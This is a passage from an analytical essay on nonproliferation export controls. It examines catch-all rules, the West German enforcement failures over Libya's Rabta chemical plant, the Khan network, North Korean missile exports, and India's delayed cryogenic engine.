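### How much a catch-all adds

Speed is the best argument for catch-all controls. A government that already has the power can notify an exporter as soon as it learns of a suspicious sale, whereas adding an item to a control list takes a year or more. A catch-all also makes it pointless to buy just below a threshold or to order parts instead of the finished machine. But each government has to pass the law beforehand, which can be slow. Japan's ministry proposed its reform in April 2024, more than two years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and took another eighteen months to put it into effect.

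The catch-all power is also of little use without intelligence. Officials learn from licence applications that someone wants to buy a listed item, but nobody applies for a licence for an unlisted one until someone is already suspicious. Britain knew about the Emerson order in advance, but governments can't count on that, and the UN panel's experience with Iran suggests that the evidence is getting harder to find.

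Governments therefore rely on exporters to notice warning signs. American guidance describes a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer, but real cases are rarely so obvious. By Nilsson's figures, more than 95 percent of American exports were subject to the regulations but not on the control list, so almost any sale could in principle need checking. He conceded that the system had at times burdened both government and industry. The burden is probably heaviest for small firms, which have no staff to investigate customers. Japan tries to reduce it by naming the riskiest goods and publishing a list of foreign organisations that need extra care. This is sensible, but it partly brings back the problem of lists, since a buyer can look for goods the ministry did not name or set up a company it has not heard of.

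The rules also differ between countries that trade freely with one another. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022) shows that seven member states, including the Netherlands, Austria and Finland, had adopted the "suspects" trigger in full. Belgium had adopted it in part, and the other nineteen, including Germany, France and Italy, had not adopted it. A Dutch firm with grounds for suspicion needed a licence for a sale that a German competitor could make without one. The German firm needed a licence only if it knew about the weapons use or its government had intervened.

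Catch-all controls are also harder to prosecute. For a listed item, a prosecutor can show that the goods matched the description and that the exporter had no licence. Under a "knows" trigger, the prosecutor must also prove what the exporter knew, which gives a dishonest firm a reason not to ask questions. A "suspects" trigger weakens the excuse of ignorance but leaves honest firms less sure what the law requires. An "informed" trigger avoids most of this difficulty because the prosecutor can produce the government's notice to the exporter. It is therefore probably the most dependable of the three, and the other two are useful mainly because they give exporters a duty to come forward.

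### When nothing crosses the border

Catch-all controls are harder to apply to intangible transfers. Suppose a European engineer explains to a foreign client, on a video call, how to keep an unlisted motor drive running steadily for months. EU law treats sending technology abroad electronically as an export, which includes describing it aloud over a voice link or making a file available online to someone outside the EU. The catch-all in Article 4 can therefore apply to the call. If the authorities have told the engineer's firm that the client may be working on nuclear weapons, the firm needs a licence before the conversation. If the firm knows this without being told, it must notify the authorities. If it only suspects this, its obligations depend on the country.

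The law therefore covers the call, and a catch-all suits it better than a list in one respect, because nobody has to write a technical description of the advice in advance. Brockmann recommends that the Australia Group put more emphasis on catch-all controls for intangible transfers. However, controls on these transfers are hard to enforce. In 1979 a British trade minister assured Parliament that officials enforced the inverter ban at the ports, but a phone call does not pass through a port. Investigators may learn of it only if someone reports it or keeps a record, and by then they cannot get the knowledge back.

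Universities have a similar problem, since teaching and joint research can pass on the same knowledge as a consulting contract. Japan revised its guidance for academic institutions alongside the 2025 reform. The EU's recommendation on research is not binding and leaves researchers responsible for complying with the law (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). The regimes' exemption for basic research helps only partly, because it isn't always clear where basic research ends.

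If Emerson was telling the truth, its first contract had given Pakistan intangible technology as well as inverters, in the form of training for engineers and detailed design information. The ban of November 1978 could keep the rest of the second order in Britain, but it could not undo the engineers' training.

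## The Rabta chemical plant and the failure to enforce German export law

In April 1988 West Germany proposed that the Australia Group control exports of chemical plants suitable for making weapons. It said it was the only country that already did so. At the group's meeting that month, delegations named some of the firms helping Libya build such a plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli. They named Japanese firms but no German ones. Yet the central supplier was Imhausen-Chemie, a firm in Lahr, West Germany, and a German embassy had passed on a tip about the firm almost three years earlier.

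A government can agree to a supplier regime's rules just by deciding to, but to enforce them it needs a law that covers what firms sell, enough officials to check, agencies that share information, penalties that deter, and ministers willing to lose exports. West Germany fell short on all of these at Rabta, though more on some than others.

The affair is unusually well documented because the Bundestag, the West German parliament, demanded a written account. The federal government's report of 15 February 1989 (Bundesregierung, 1989) lists by date the warnings the government had received, including secret intelligence, and what each agency did about them. The government was defending itself, but many of the entries are damaging. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders, 1990), a study finished a year later in Brussels, adds the Belgian side of the affair and describes how German licensing worked.

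### The Hong Kong contract

West Germany had tightened its law in August 1984, after reports that German firms were supplying Iraq's chemical weapons program. Until then, exporters of chemical plants had needed a licence only for equipment "specially constructed" to make warfare agents. The new rule required one for any plant or component suitable for making certain highly toxic compounds, unless it was going to another industrial democracy. Three months later, Imhausen signed a 32.4-million-mark contract to supply know-how for a pharmaceutical plant to Pen Tsao, a Hong Kong company with which it had close ties. The rule did not cover know-how, which needed a licence only if it was going to the communist bloc.

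According to Zanders, Imhausen built a factory in Hong Kong as cover for a project of the same name at Rabta. Ihsan Barbouti, a businessman who appeared to be close to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, placed orders through companies in several countries, many of which had little more than an address. Some suppliers apparently believed they were equipping the Hong Kong factory, or a different kind of factory. Shipping papers listed false destinations. Some of the cargo went through Belgium, which then required no licence for chemicals in transit and physically inspected at most 2 percent of shipments.

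Much of what Imhausen did was therefore legal, or looked legal on paper. The government conceded in its report that German engineers could help build a weapons plant in Libya without committing a crime. Hardware was also hard to classify. The Bundesregierung's *Zum Problem einer Proliferation von chemischen Massenvernichtungsmitteln* (1990), an answer to questions from the Green party, discusses an electronic control system that had probably gone to Libya. The licensing office had certified to the manufacturer that the standard version needed no licence for any country, so it had no reason to ask about the destination. The system would have needed a licence only if someone had specially programmed it to run listed equipment.

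### Eight years of warnings

The BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, reported in April 1980 that Libya was said to be developing a chemical weapons plant with the help of East and West German experts. It thought the site might be an ordinary chemical factory and ruled out any knowing involvement by German firms. In later reports it placed the plant at Abu Kammash, which was a mistake, and then at a nuclear research centre. It first mentioned Rabta in June 1987.

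The best early tip came from the embassy in Moscow, which reported on 5 July 1985 that Imhausen had a contract for a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong and that a state-owned German company was taking part. Specialists working on the project doubted this account because the customer had made odd design requests and was hiding the location. The embassy's source mentioned Libya as the real destination. The foreign ministry forwarded the report within three days. The economics ministry had the licensing office check whether Imhausen had applied for an export licence, and the company had not. The BND replied that it knew nothing about the matter, that many German firms could build such a plant, and that the design requests proved nothing. The government's chronology records no further action on the tip.

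The licensing office checked its files for Imhausen three more times in 1988 and again found no applications, but a firm that means to evade export controls does not apply for a licence. The office was badly understaffed. Zanders gives a figure of about 80 people for some 80,000 applications a year, or four or five per person every working day, and few of the staff had technical training. But more staff reviewing applications would not have caught Imhausen, because it never applied.

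Customs had to find exports that never came before the licensing office, and it was poorly equipped to do so. West Germany sent out about 15 million export consignments a year, while customs had 105 auditors, who carried out about 1,000 export audits a year. Exporters already had to declare the type of goods and their destination, but the declarations went to the statistics office, which secrecy rules barred from sharing the data with investigators. France, Britain and the United States all had export-tracking systems that West Germany lacked.

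The agencies also failed to share what they knew. In October 1986 a foreign service asked West Germany's domestic intelligence agency about the Frankfurt branch of Barbouti's company, IBI, and mentioned that IBI was building a microbiological research centre in Libya. The agency confirmed that the branch existed, saw no link to terrorism, kept no record and told no other office. In March 1988 customs investigators heard that IBI might be involved in illegal technology transfers. They closed the case within days, partly because they had no evidence that the company did business with Libya.

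### American pressure and official denials

On 18 May 1988 the American embassy gave the foreign ministry a note naming Imhausen as a supplier of equipment for a probable chemical weapons plant. The ministry asked for details and received none. It suggested that customs consider auditing the firms in the note. The finance ministry, which ran customs, ordered an audit of a firm accused of modifying Libyan aircraft. It did not order an audit of Imhausen because the note did not specify what Imhausen had exported. Yet according to an annex to the government's own report, customs could audit a firm without suspecting it of anything.

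In July a friendly intelligence service identified Imhausen, Pen Tsao and IBI. Customs investigators decided to work covertly to avoid alerting them. This was reasonable, but Imhausen staff had reportedly moved documents abroad that spring after reading about the Libyan program in the New York Times. The finance ministry finally ordered an audit on 29 December, when newspapers were about to publish the story and secrecy had become pointless. By 18 January the auditors had obtained the Hong Kong contract.

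An audit in June would have found the same contract, which was legal, but ministers would have known about it seven months earlier, while the plant was still unfinished. In January 1989 German and American experts agreed that Libya could neither complete the plant nor repair damage from an accident there without foreign help. Cutting off Libya's suppliers would therefore probably have delayed the plant.

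Washington pressed harder that autumn. Chancellor Helmut Kohl first heard of Imhausen's possible role in October, and in November the director of the CIA briefed him in person. The foreign ministry wrote in notes for its minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, that officials had found no sign that Germans had broken export law, and that the government could not stop Germans from merely working at the plant. In January 1989 the opposition introduced a motion in the Bundestag deploring the "contradictory and incomplete" information the government had given. Four weeks later the government reported that Libya had intended Rabta for chemical weapons from the start.

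The American senator Jesse Helms argued in *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989) that German officials knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. He counted 24 BND reports on Libya's chemical weapons and seven American diplomatic notes, and pointed out that Genscher did not see the American note of May 1988 until January 1989. Helms's count makes the warnings look clearer than they were, since many of the reports concerned the wrong site or named no German firm. As late as May 1988, the BND said that no West German firms had come to its attention at Rabta. German officials also had some reason to distrust American claims about Libya, which the United States had bombed in 1986.

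The best evidence on political will comes from a German court. Zanders, drawing on the arms trade researcher Michael Brzoska, writes that firms caught exporting weapons illegally had received only short probation terms. In one case the court found that experience had led the firm to believe the government was "not very intent on enforcing controls". One West German worker in four depended on exports, and the trade law required officials to restrict trade as little as possible. This suggests that officials always gave exporters the benefit of the doubt until an ally made that embarrassing, but it doesn't show that ministers wanted Libya to have the plant.

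### Arrests and sentences

Investigators searched three firms on 25 January 1989. Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, the head of Imhausen-Chemie, resigned in March, and the authorities arrested him in May on suspicion of export offences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Tied to Libya Held*. JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas* reports that he pleaded guilty in June 1990 to export violations and tax evasion but still maintained the plant was for medicines. In TIME's *West Germany The Wages of Death*, however, he admits that he realised the plant's purpose soon after taking the contract in 1984. The court in Mannheim sentenced him to five years.

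Prosecutors could bring only export and tax charges, because helping a foreign state to make chemical weapons was not itself a crime. An export offence carried at most three years, so the tax charge probably added to the sentence. Prosecutors also had to prove that the exports had actually done harm, for instance by seriously disturbing West Germany's foreign relations. The foreign ministry certified such a disturbance on 19 January 1989, when American protests had made it hard to deny. Without those protests, the same exports might not have met the test.

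In October 1991 the court sentenced three more Imhausen employees. The chief chemist received 16 months, an engineer 14 months, and another designer a suspended sentence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. Twelve cases were still pending. By TIME's figures, Hippenstiel-Imhausen had made a $12 million profit on a $150 million contract. A firm that expected to escape detection or, at worst, get probation therefore had good reason to take the risk.

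### German supplies to Iraq

A similar lapse occurred with exports to Iraq's program. Helms told the Senate that in November 1983 the United States had sent West Germany a note about German suppliers to Iraq. In 1984 the West German government told parliament that the plants in question were standard catalogue items unsuitable for making chemical weapons. In December 1988 it reported that experts consulted by investigators expected to be able to prove the opposite. When the Greens asked about the contradiction, the government replied that each answer reflected what it had known at the time. That may be true, but prosecutors did not open their investigation until late 1987, and in March 1990 they could not say when it would finish.

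Thyssen and Karl Kolb, which German authorities were investigating over Iraq, are also among the firms that Zanders lists as contributors to Rabta. *Poison Gas Laws* (1990), a New York Times opinion article by Gary Milhollin and Jennifer Weeks of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, calls Iraq's main poison gas plant, at Samarra, German-built.

In the Iraqi case, however, the main weakness was the law itself, because many of the sales that caused the outcry took place before West Germany tightened its rules in August 1984. Other countries had similar gaps. In 1983 the Belgian subsidiary of an American oil company legally sold Iraq 500 tons of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, because Belgium had no controls on chemical exports. Germany has still not fully established what its own firms did. The Bundesregierung's *Deutsche Zulieferungen an die Chemiewaffenprogramme* (2015),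 an answer about supplies to Iraq and Syria, stated that the government had a strong interest in finding out whether German firms had exported goods illegally.

### The reforms of 1989–92

The government announced its reforms in the same report that described the failures. It quickly made the changes it could make by regulation, but the ones that needed a vote in parliament took much longer.

| Weakness at the time of Rabta | Change | Date |
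|---|---|---|
| Know-how for chemical plants could go to Libya without a licence | Licence for transfers to countries outside the OECD, the club of industrial democracies | April 1989 |
| An export offence carried at most three years and required proof of actual harm | Maximum of five years; proof of danger enough | 1990 |
| Helping to make chemical weapons abroad was not a crime | Prison term of 2 to 15 years | November 1990 |
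| Customs investigators had little information before a shipment left | Better access to licensing data; power to monitor suspects' mail and telephones | 1990–92 |
| A general trade office handled licensing with few specialists | Separate Federal Export Office | April 1992 |

The criminal law was the most contentious part. Parliament missed the 1 January 1990 deadline for bringing it into force. In March the governing parties voted down an opposition version, according to JTA's *Politics Delay West German Law to Bar Export of Lethal Chemicals* (1990). Zanders reports that the Christian Democrats wanted shorter sentences than the government had proposed. By then Libya had reportedly begun making mustard gas at Rabta, and American officials were again accusing German firms of helping. Parliament passed the law that November, almost two years after the affair became public.

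The reforms did not stop German sales to Libya. *Libya's Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Sinai, 1997) reports that Libya responded to the exposure of Rabta by starting an underground plant at Tarhunah. *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen* (Bundesregierung, 1996) includes questions to the government about three Germans who allegedly bought control systems for the Tarhunah plant through a web of companies between 1990 and 1993. The method was much the same as at Rabta, and some of the sales must have happened after the new criminal law took effect.

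Prosecutors did pursue the sellers, charging three businessmen in 1996. Two went to prison in 1997, and the third fled to Lebanon and received a suspended sentence after his return, according to DW's *German Sentenced Over Libyan Weapons Deal* (2008). The Mail & Guardian's *German Jailed for Building Weapons Plant in Libya* (2001) reported that a Stuttgart court jailed an engineer that year for two and a half years for helping to equip a Libyan chemical weapons plant. So German authorities had become better at punishing illegal exports, but in the case of the control systems they filed charges three years after the last delivery. The convictions may understate how much the reforms achieved, because a firm that turns down an order seldom appears in court records.

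### Whether scandal shows failure or brings improvement

Milhollin and Weeks, writing before parliament had passed the criminal law, took Rabta as proof that the system was failing. A government that belonged to the regime had received warnings for years, acted only when an ally went public, and then let its reforms stall. They overstate one point when they write that Bonn had known since 1986 that a German firm was supervising construction. In its January 1986 report, the BND said only that an employee of a German company was thought to have directed work at a different site, which it could not confirm. But the delays of 1990 support their broader complaint.

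Rabta can also be read as evidence that scandals improve supplier regimes. The European Commission had proposed common controls on precursors in 1984, but the member states had failed to adopt them. A British minister told Parliament that they adopted controls on eight chemicals on 20 February 1989 (Hansard, 1989), five days after the German report. Belgium began to license chemicals in transit that December. By March 1990 West Germany controlled 50 precursors, more than a year before the Australia Group agreed on the same number. The group also took up controls on chemical equipment, which West Germany had proposed before the scandal broke. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, especially after the Gulf War, but Rabta seems to have made it happen sooner.

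Both readings are partly right, because scandal is better at changing rules than at getting them enforced. After a scandal, governments usually close the gap that the last offender used. The Iraqi scandal of 1984 led West Germany to control chemical plants, and Imhausen sold know-how instead. Such reform also depends on someone discovering the sales and being willing to embarrass a friendly government. The United States did both in the Rabta case, although its information was often too vague for a court to use. The suppliers' own meetings did not expose Imhausen, even though West German officials attended them.

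By the 1990s the German government was at least quicker to use its powers. A German company had sold Libya the boring machines for the tunnels at Tarhunah, and Sinai reports that the government ordered the company to stop supplying spare parts. Libya then bought the parts from companies in China, India and Southeast Asia.

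## Outside suppliers and home production as limits on denial

A country that can't import an item from a regime's participating states can buy it from an outside supplier, as Libya did with its tunnel parts, or make it at home (indigenization). Denial can therefore delay a program only until its own engineers can replace the import or an outside supplier can deliver it, whichever comes first.

Some outside suppliers have only recently developed such weapons themselves. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) use the term second-tier proliferation for trade among developing countries that have different technical strengths and help one another's nuclear and missile programs. First-tier proliferation is their term for cases in which the technology comes from member states of the Zangger Committee or the Nuclear Suppliers Group, or from companies in those states.

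### A simple model of delay

The numbers in the following example are made up. A program needs two inputs and pursues both at once. It gets each by the quickest available route and can't finish until the slower one arrives.

| | Import from a participating state | Buy from an outside supplier | Make at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
| Input B | 2 years | No seller | 3 years |

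Under free trade, A arrives after one year and B after two, so the program takes two years. If the participating states refuse to sell either input, the program buys A from the outside supplier in two years and makes B in three. It then takes three years, one more than under free trade. Without the outside supplier, the program would have to make A at home and would take six years, so denial would delay it by four years instead of one.

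The remaining year of delay comes entirely from B. If the participating states controlled only A, they would cause no delay, because A would arrive from the outside supplier at the same time as the imported B. So a regime gains most by controlling items that nobody else sells and that are hard to make.

Home production also affects whether the outside supplier is worth shutting down. If the program's engineers could make A in three years instead of six, shutting down the supplier would add no delay, since the program would have to wait three years for B anyway.

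Real programs also waste time on failed purchases, run short of money and receive parts that don't work. The model leaves out these problems, and it assumes that a government can organise the work once it has the inputs, which is not always true.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands on centrifuges for Urenco, a European enrichment company. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials, according to a chronology from the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Pakistan also bought an entire plant from West Germany to turn uranium powder into the gas that centrifuges need. Even so, it seems to have begun producing highly enriched uranium only in 1985–86, about ten years after Khan's return.

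Pakistan then became a supplier. Khan's laboratory had started with the P-1, a centrifuge with aluminium rotors, and by 1995 it had switched to the P-2, which had steel rotors and about twice the output. In 1994 and 1995, Khan's associate Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Dubai businessman, sold Iran two containers of surplus Pakistani centrifuge equipment for $3 million. With this equipment and other parts, Iran could reportedly assemble 500 working P-1 machines by 1995.

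Libya was a bigger customer. Braun and Chyba cite estimates that it paid the network about $100 million for what was meant to be an almost complete enrichment plant. Libya also received a workable bomb design. A Malaysian firm made centrifuge parts for the plant, and a Turkish firm bought motors and frequency converters, the kind of equipment that Britain had tried to keep from Pakistan in 1978. The goods went through Dubai to hide their destination.

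In October 2003, authorities stopped the German-owned ship BBC China at Taranto, Italy, and found components for several thousand P-2 centrifuges. They missed the Turkish parts on board, which were discovered only when the ship docked in Tripoli the following March, after Libya had given up its nuclear program.

The Khan network was only partly a case of outside supply. Several of its members were European engineers who had worked for Urenco's suppliers and later set up consulting companies. Their governments belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so their involvement reflected a failure to enforce export controls, much like Rabta. Better policing in Europe might have stopped the consultants, but it could not have stopped Khan's laboratory from selling its old machines.

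### North Korean missiles

According to Braun and Chyba, North Korea bought several Soviet-made Scud-B missiles from Egypt in the late 1970s and learned to build its own by copying them. It later sold missiles to Iran, Egypt, Syria, Libya, Yemen, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan. These sales did not break any commitment under the MTCR because North Korea has never joined it.

In *Ballistic Trajectory*, Pollack reconstructed the missile trade from unclassified American data. He found that North Korea supplied more than 40 percent of the roughly 1,200 ballistic missiles that developing countries received from abroad between 1987 and 2009. North Korea delivered over 80 percent of its share by the end of 1993.

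Pollack attributes the fall in missile sales after 1993 mainly to lower demand rather than to export controls. North Korea had sold production equipment as well as missiles, and Iran and Pakistan learned to make their own. Buyers such as the United Arab Emirates already had the few missiles they wanted, and the 1991 Gulf War had made aircraft, cruise missiles and missile defences look more useful. American pressure also put off some customers. The Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to intercept weapons shipments, began in 2003, so it cannot explain a decline that started ten years earlier.

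Seizures of North Korean missile parts and materials peaked between 1996 and 2000, which fits Pollack's view that customers were moving from buying missiles to building them. Once a customer has its own factory, shutting down the original seller has much less effect. Some customers also became potential sellers. There is evidence that Khan's laboratory was marketing missiles based on North Korean technology by 1999, and American intelligence agencies say that Iran has offered at least one type for export.

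Export controls still affected what these countries could buy. Pollack credits the MTCR and similar promises by China with reducing the range and sophistication of missiles on the market. North Korea mostly offered liquid-fuelled missiles, which are relatively hard to maintain and operate. Its customers got missiles sooner than they could have made them, but the missiles were often worse than those established suppliers might have sold them.

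### Proliferation rings

Pakistan and North Korea also traded with each other. North Korea provided its Nodong missile, and Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998. Pakistan was short of hard currency, and Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending centrifuge designs and parts to North Korea at about that time. North Korea had frozen its plutonium program under a 1994 agreement with the United States and wanted another route to a bomb.

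Braun and Chyba call such networks "proliferation rings". They argue that members can fill the gaps in one another's programs, which makes weapons cheaper and quicker to develop. If the rings grow unchecked, their members will no longer need suppliers in industrial countries, and export controls will become "moot". In 2004 they did not know whether they were seeing a few last hard cases or the start of a pattern, but they thought governments should assume it was a pattern.

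Their argument that rings save time is plausible, but their evidence is thin. Pakistan started its program in 1972 and took about thirteen years to produce highly enriched uranium. The CIA estimated that North Korea had begun developing centrifuges in 2000 and could have a plant fully working by mid-decade, which would have halved the usual time. But the starting date was uncertain, and the finishing date was a forecast. North Korea first showed foreign visitors an enrichment plant in November 2010, although it may have had a secret one earlier.

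North Korea also still needed suppliers in industrial countries. It reportedly bought British-made aluminium tubes from a German company, enough for about 4,000 centrifuges, with shipping papers that named a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the recipient. Authorities stopped the shipment in Egypt. Pakistan had given North Korea the designs, but the rotor material was still slow to obtain, and export controls could still delay it.

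Missile cooperation outlasted Khan's network. A December 2023 report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2023) cites UN experts' findings that North Korea was working with Syria as late as 2019 and with Iran as late as 2020.

### India's cryogenic engine

India's cryogenic rocket engine shows how long home production can take when nobody will sell the technology. A cryogenic engine burns extremely cold liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and it gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines. India's space agency, ISRO, wanted one for the upper stage of a rocket for launching heavy satellites. It had already tested a small version with one tonne of thrust, according to Frontline's *The cryogenic quest*.

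ISRO signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for two engines and the technology to make more. In a May 1992 statement reproduced by FAS, the US government said that all MTCR participants had judged the deal inconsistent with the guidelines. Washington imposed sanctions on both agencies that month, and a year later Russia, which had inherited the contract, backed out, as The Hindu recounts. The two sides then renegotiated, and FlightGlobal reported that Russia would supply seven finished engines but not the technology.

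In July 1993 ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, predicted that a rocket with an Indian-made cryogenic engine would be ready to fly in about four years. The project began in April 1994. An ISRO engineer recalled in Frontline's *S. Ramakrishnan* that the first engine blew up on the ground after leaking hydrogen caught fire and cut a command line. The first flight test, in April 2010, failed, according to a government answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. A later answer in the Parliament of India (2014) reported that the first successful flight took place on 5 January 2014, almost twenty years after the project began.

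Denial did not cause all of that delay. Even with full Russian help, ISRO would have needed several years to learn to build the engine. If Rao's forecast is a fair guide to how long this would have taken, denial delayed India by up to about fifteen years, but engineers' forecasts tend to be optimistic, so the true figure is probably lower. Some Russian technology also reached India in 1992 and 1993.

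An article in Frontline argues that ISRO's own choices also slowed its work, and that it would have had a cryogenic engine much earlier if it had continued a related project of its own. ISRO chose instead to rely on a French engine that about 35 of its engineers had spent 100 person-years in France helping to develop. The seven Russian engines let India fly the new rocket in the meantime, but they may also have made developing an Indian engine less urgent.

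Treating space rockets like missiles caused a long delay to India's satellite launcher but little or none to its missile program. Cryogenic propellants boil away, so a missile that uses them can't be kept fuelled and ready to launch, and The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) notes that no country has deployed a missile with such an engine. Ghoshal, in *India’s GSLV Mark III*, adds that India was already using solid fuel in its long-range missiles. It tested one of these, the Agni-V, with a range of more than 5,000 km, in April 2012, before its cryogenic engine had flown successfully.

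### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

American officials understood the limits of denial from the beginning. George Vest, the State Department official who worked on the 1975 nuclear guidelines, wrote that they closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development of weapons, according to the National Security Archive. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, argues that this limit now makes export controls inadequate as the main defence against nuclear proliferation.

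Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that suppliers could control. He studied the history of about twenty centrifuge programs, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and drew on formerly secret American and British studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make centrifuges.

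He estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes him as saying that such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million.

In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British ambassador Peter Jenkins reports that Kemp found thirteen of the twenty states that had built enrichment plants had done so without outside help. But those thirteen may not be typical of the countries that export controls are meant to stop, since they include industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, neither of which built nuclear weapons.

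The countries that most worried suppliers usually bought what they needed. A summary of a presentation called *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on foreign purchases. German centrifuge experts gave Iraq enough help that, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, it would probably have had centrifuge plants by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

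These purchases don't prove Kemp wrong. A government in a hurry takes the quickest route, so Pakistan's purchases show that importing was faster, not that Pakistan could never have managed without imports. But this also weakens his case against controls. If imports saved these programs several years, stopping the imports would have delayed them by that long, even if they could eventually have built everything at home.

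Kemp accepts much of this. He thinks export controls can make centrifuges harder to build and keep a country from building high-performance machines, and he does not want to abolish the controls. Lower performance can matter a great deal. By Braun and Chyba's figures, enriching the uranium for one efficient bomb takes about 3,000 separative work units, the standard measure of a centrifuge's output. A P-1 produces two or three units a year, so a plant needs 1,000 to 1,500 machines to make enough for one bomb each year. If home-built machines produced only one unit a year, the plant would need 3,000 of them, or two to three times as long with the same number.

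He also accepts that some governments can't run the research program. He says political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technical barriers can make such problems worse. This may explain why Libya never built a working plant, even though a network was willing to sell it almost everything.

### What home production costs the buyer

Defenders of export controls reply that home production is slow, expensive and unreliable. India's engine supports them on all three points. It took almost twenty years to develop, and one engine exploded on the ground and another failed in flight, even though India was unusually capable and had a long-established space program. The argument is weaker for basic centrifuges, which are much easier to make. The time gained by denial depends on the item and probably shrinks as ordinary industry improves.

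Supporters also argue that home production is easier to detect. That is probably true of missiles, because a country developing its own has to test engines and fly prototypes, which other countries can observe. It is much less certain for centrifuges. Braun and Chyba note that a government can split them among small sites, although the plants that turn uranium into gas and then into metal are harder to hide.

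Home production can also remove a source of intelligence, because import records don't show parts that a country makes itself. Investigators learned about the Libyan and North Korean programs partly from shipments of parts. An MIT News article says that American intelligence on North Korea relied largely on counting imports, since officials assumed the country could not do advanced engineering.

The most important reply is that governments can use the time that export controls gain. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, acknowledged that these controls cannot completely block proliferation, but argued that they raise the cost and difficulty of a program and so "buy valuable time" for other efforts (U.S. Government Printing Office, 1994).

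That time was useful in Libya, which had spent years negotiating to end the sanctions on it and still had no working enrichment plant when it approached Britain in March 2003. It renounced the program that December, two months after the seizure at Taranto. Libya's own shortcomings probably caused more of the delay than export controls did, but the seizure kept the most advanced centrifuges from arriving during the talks.

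Washington made less use of the time it gained in Pakistan. Slowing Pakistan's purchases had given it a few more years to apply pressure, but it chose not to apply much because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army, which left Afghanistan in 1989. From 1985, American law allowed most military aid to continue only if the president certified every year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush made the certification, with growing discomfort, until 1990. Pakistan began producing highly enriched uranium during those years.

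Kemp thinks governments should do more to address why states want nuclear weapons, by reducing the threats they face and making the weapons less prestigious. This is compatible with the argument that export controls are a stopgap. Even by his account, the controls can slow some programs, but a political solution has to replace them before states can make the restricted goods themselves.

### Whether denial creates new suppliers

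Denial could also create new suppliers, which would weaken it. Sidhu argues in Arms Control Today that the MTCR increased domestic support for missile programs and so helped produce a second tier of missile suppliers. A buyer that has built its own factory can sell to others and may need export sales to pay for the factory.

North Korea, the most important of these suppliers, acquired its Egyptian Scuds years before the MTCR existed and was already selling missiles when the controls began. The controls more likely helped it find customers than made it a supplier. After 1993, when established exporters had largely stopped selling complete missiles, North Korea supplied almost two-thirds of the few that developing countries still imported.

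Refusals sent some buyers to other sellers, sometimes for more dangerous weapons. After Iran began firing Scuds at Iraqi cities in 1985, Saudi Arabia asked the United States for short-range Lance missiles. The United States refused, so the Saudis bought Chinese missiles with a range of 2,700 km, according to Bowen. Pakistan agreed in 1989 to buy 34 Chinese M-11s. When Washington pressed China to follow the MTCR's rules, Pakistan apparently turned to North Korea for the Nodong, which could carry a heavier payload at least three times as far. If reports of a barter are right, Pakistan paid for the Nodong partly with centrifuge technology, so restricting missiles may have helped spread nuclear technology.

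Pakistan built a network of middlemen and front companies to get around export controls, and Khan later used the same methods to sell centrifuges to Iran and Libya. Without controls, he might never have needed such a network, but Pakistan would have had centrifuges sooner, and Iran and Libya could have bought theirs directly from Europe.

A longer-term worry, which now extends to Chinese chipmaking, is that denial strengthens the rival it targets. *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), an essay from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, claims that the American embargo of 1950 pushed China into siding with the Soviet Union, which then supplied 156 major industrial projects. This is doubtful because China had signed an alliance with Moscow in February 1950, months before it entered the Korean War and Washington imposed the embargo. The embargo probably made China more dependent on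 an ally it had already chosen.

The essay also presents India's space program as a success that denial encouraged. India developed cheap launchers, but its cryogenic engine took so long that it is a poor example of such success. India also did not become another North Korea. It joined the MTCR in 2016, so a country that learns to make what others refuse to sell can later help restrict the trade.

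China and Russia could do far more than North Korea to help a program that other suppliers had cut off. *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, a 2020 report by the American research institutes CNAS and CSIS, predicted that both countries' rivalry with the United States would probably impede cooperation on nonproliferation. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Russia also belongs to the MTCR, but membership would not stop either government from approving a sale that other members had refused.

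## Whether supplier regimes are legitimate

France raised the best-known objection to supplier regimes in early 1975, before it had joined one, when its diplomats told the Americans that the planned nuclear suppliers' group would look like a cartel. According to the National Security Archive, they also called an American proposal for special limits on sensitive nuclear exports to unstable countries "dangerous ground", presumably because the suppliers would have to decide which countries were unstable. Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, which gave France a veto, but the countries that France had worried about offending were not in the group and had no veto.

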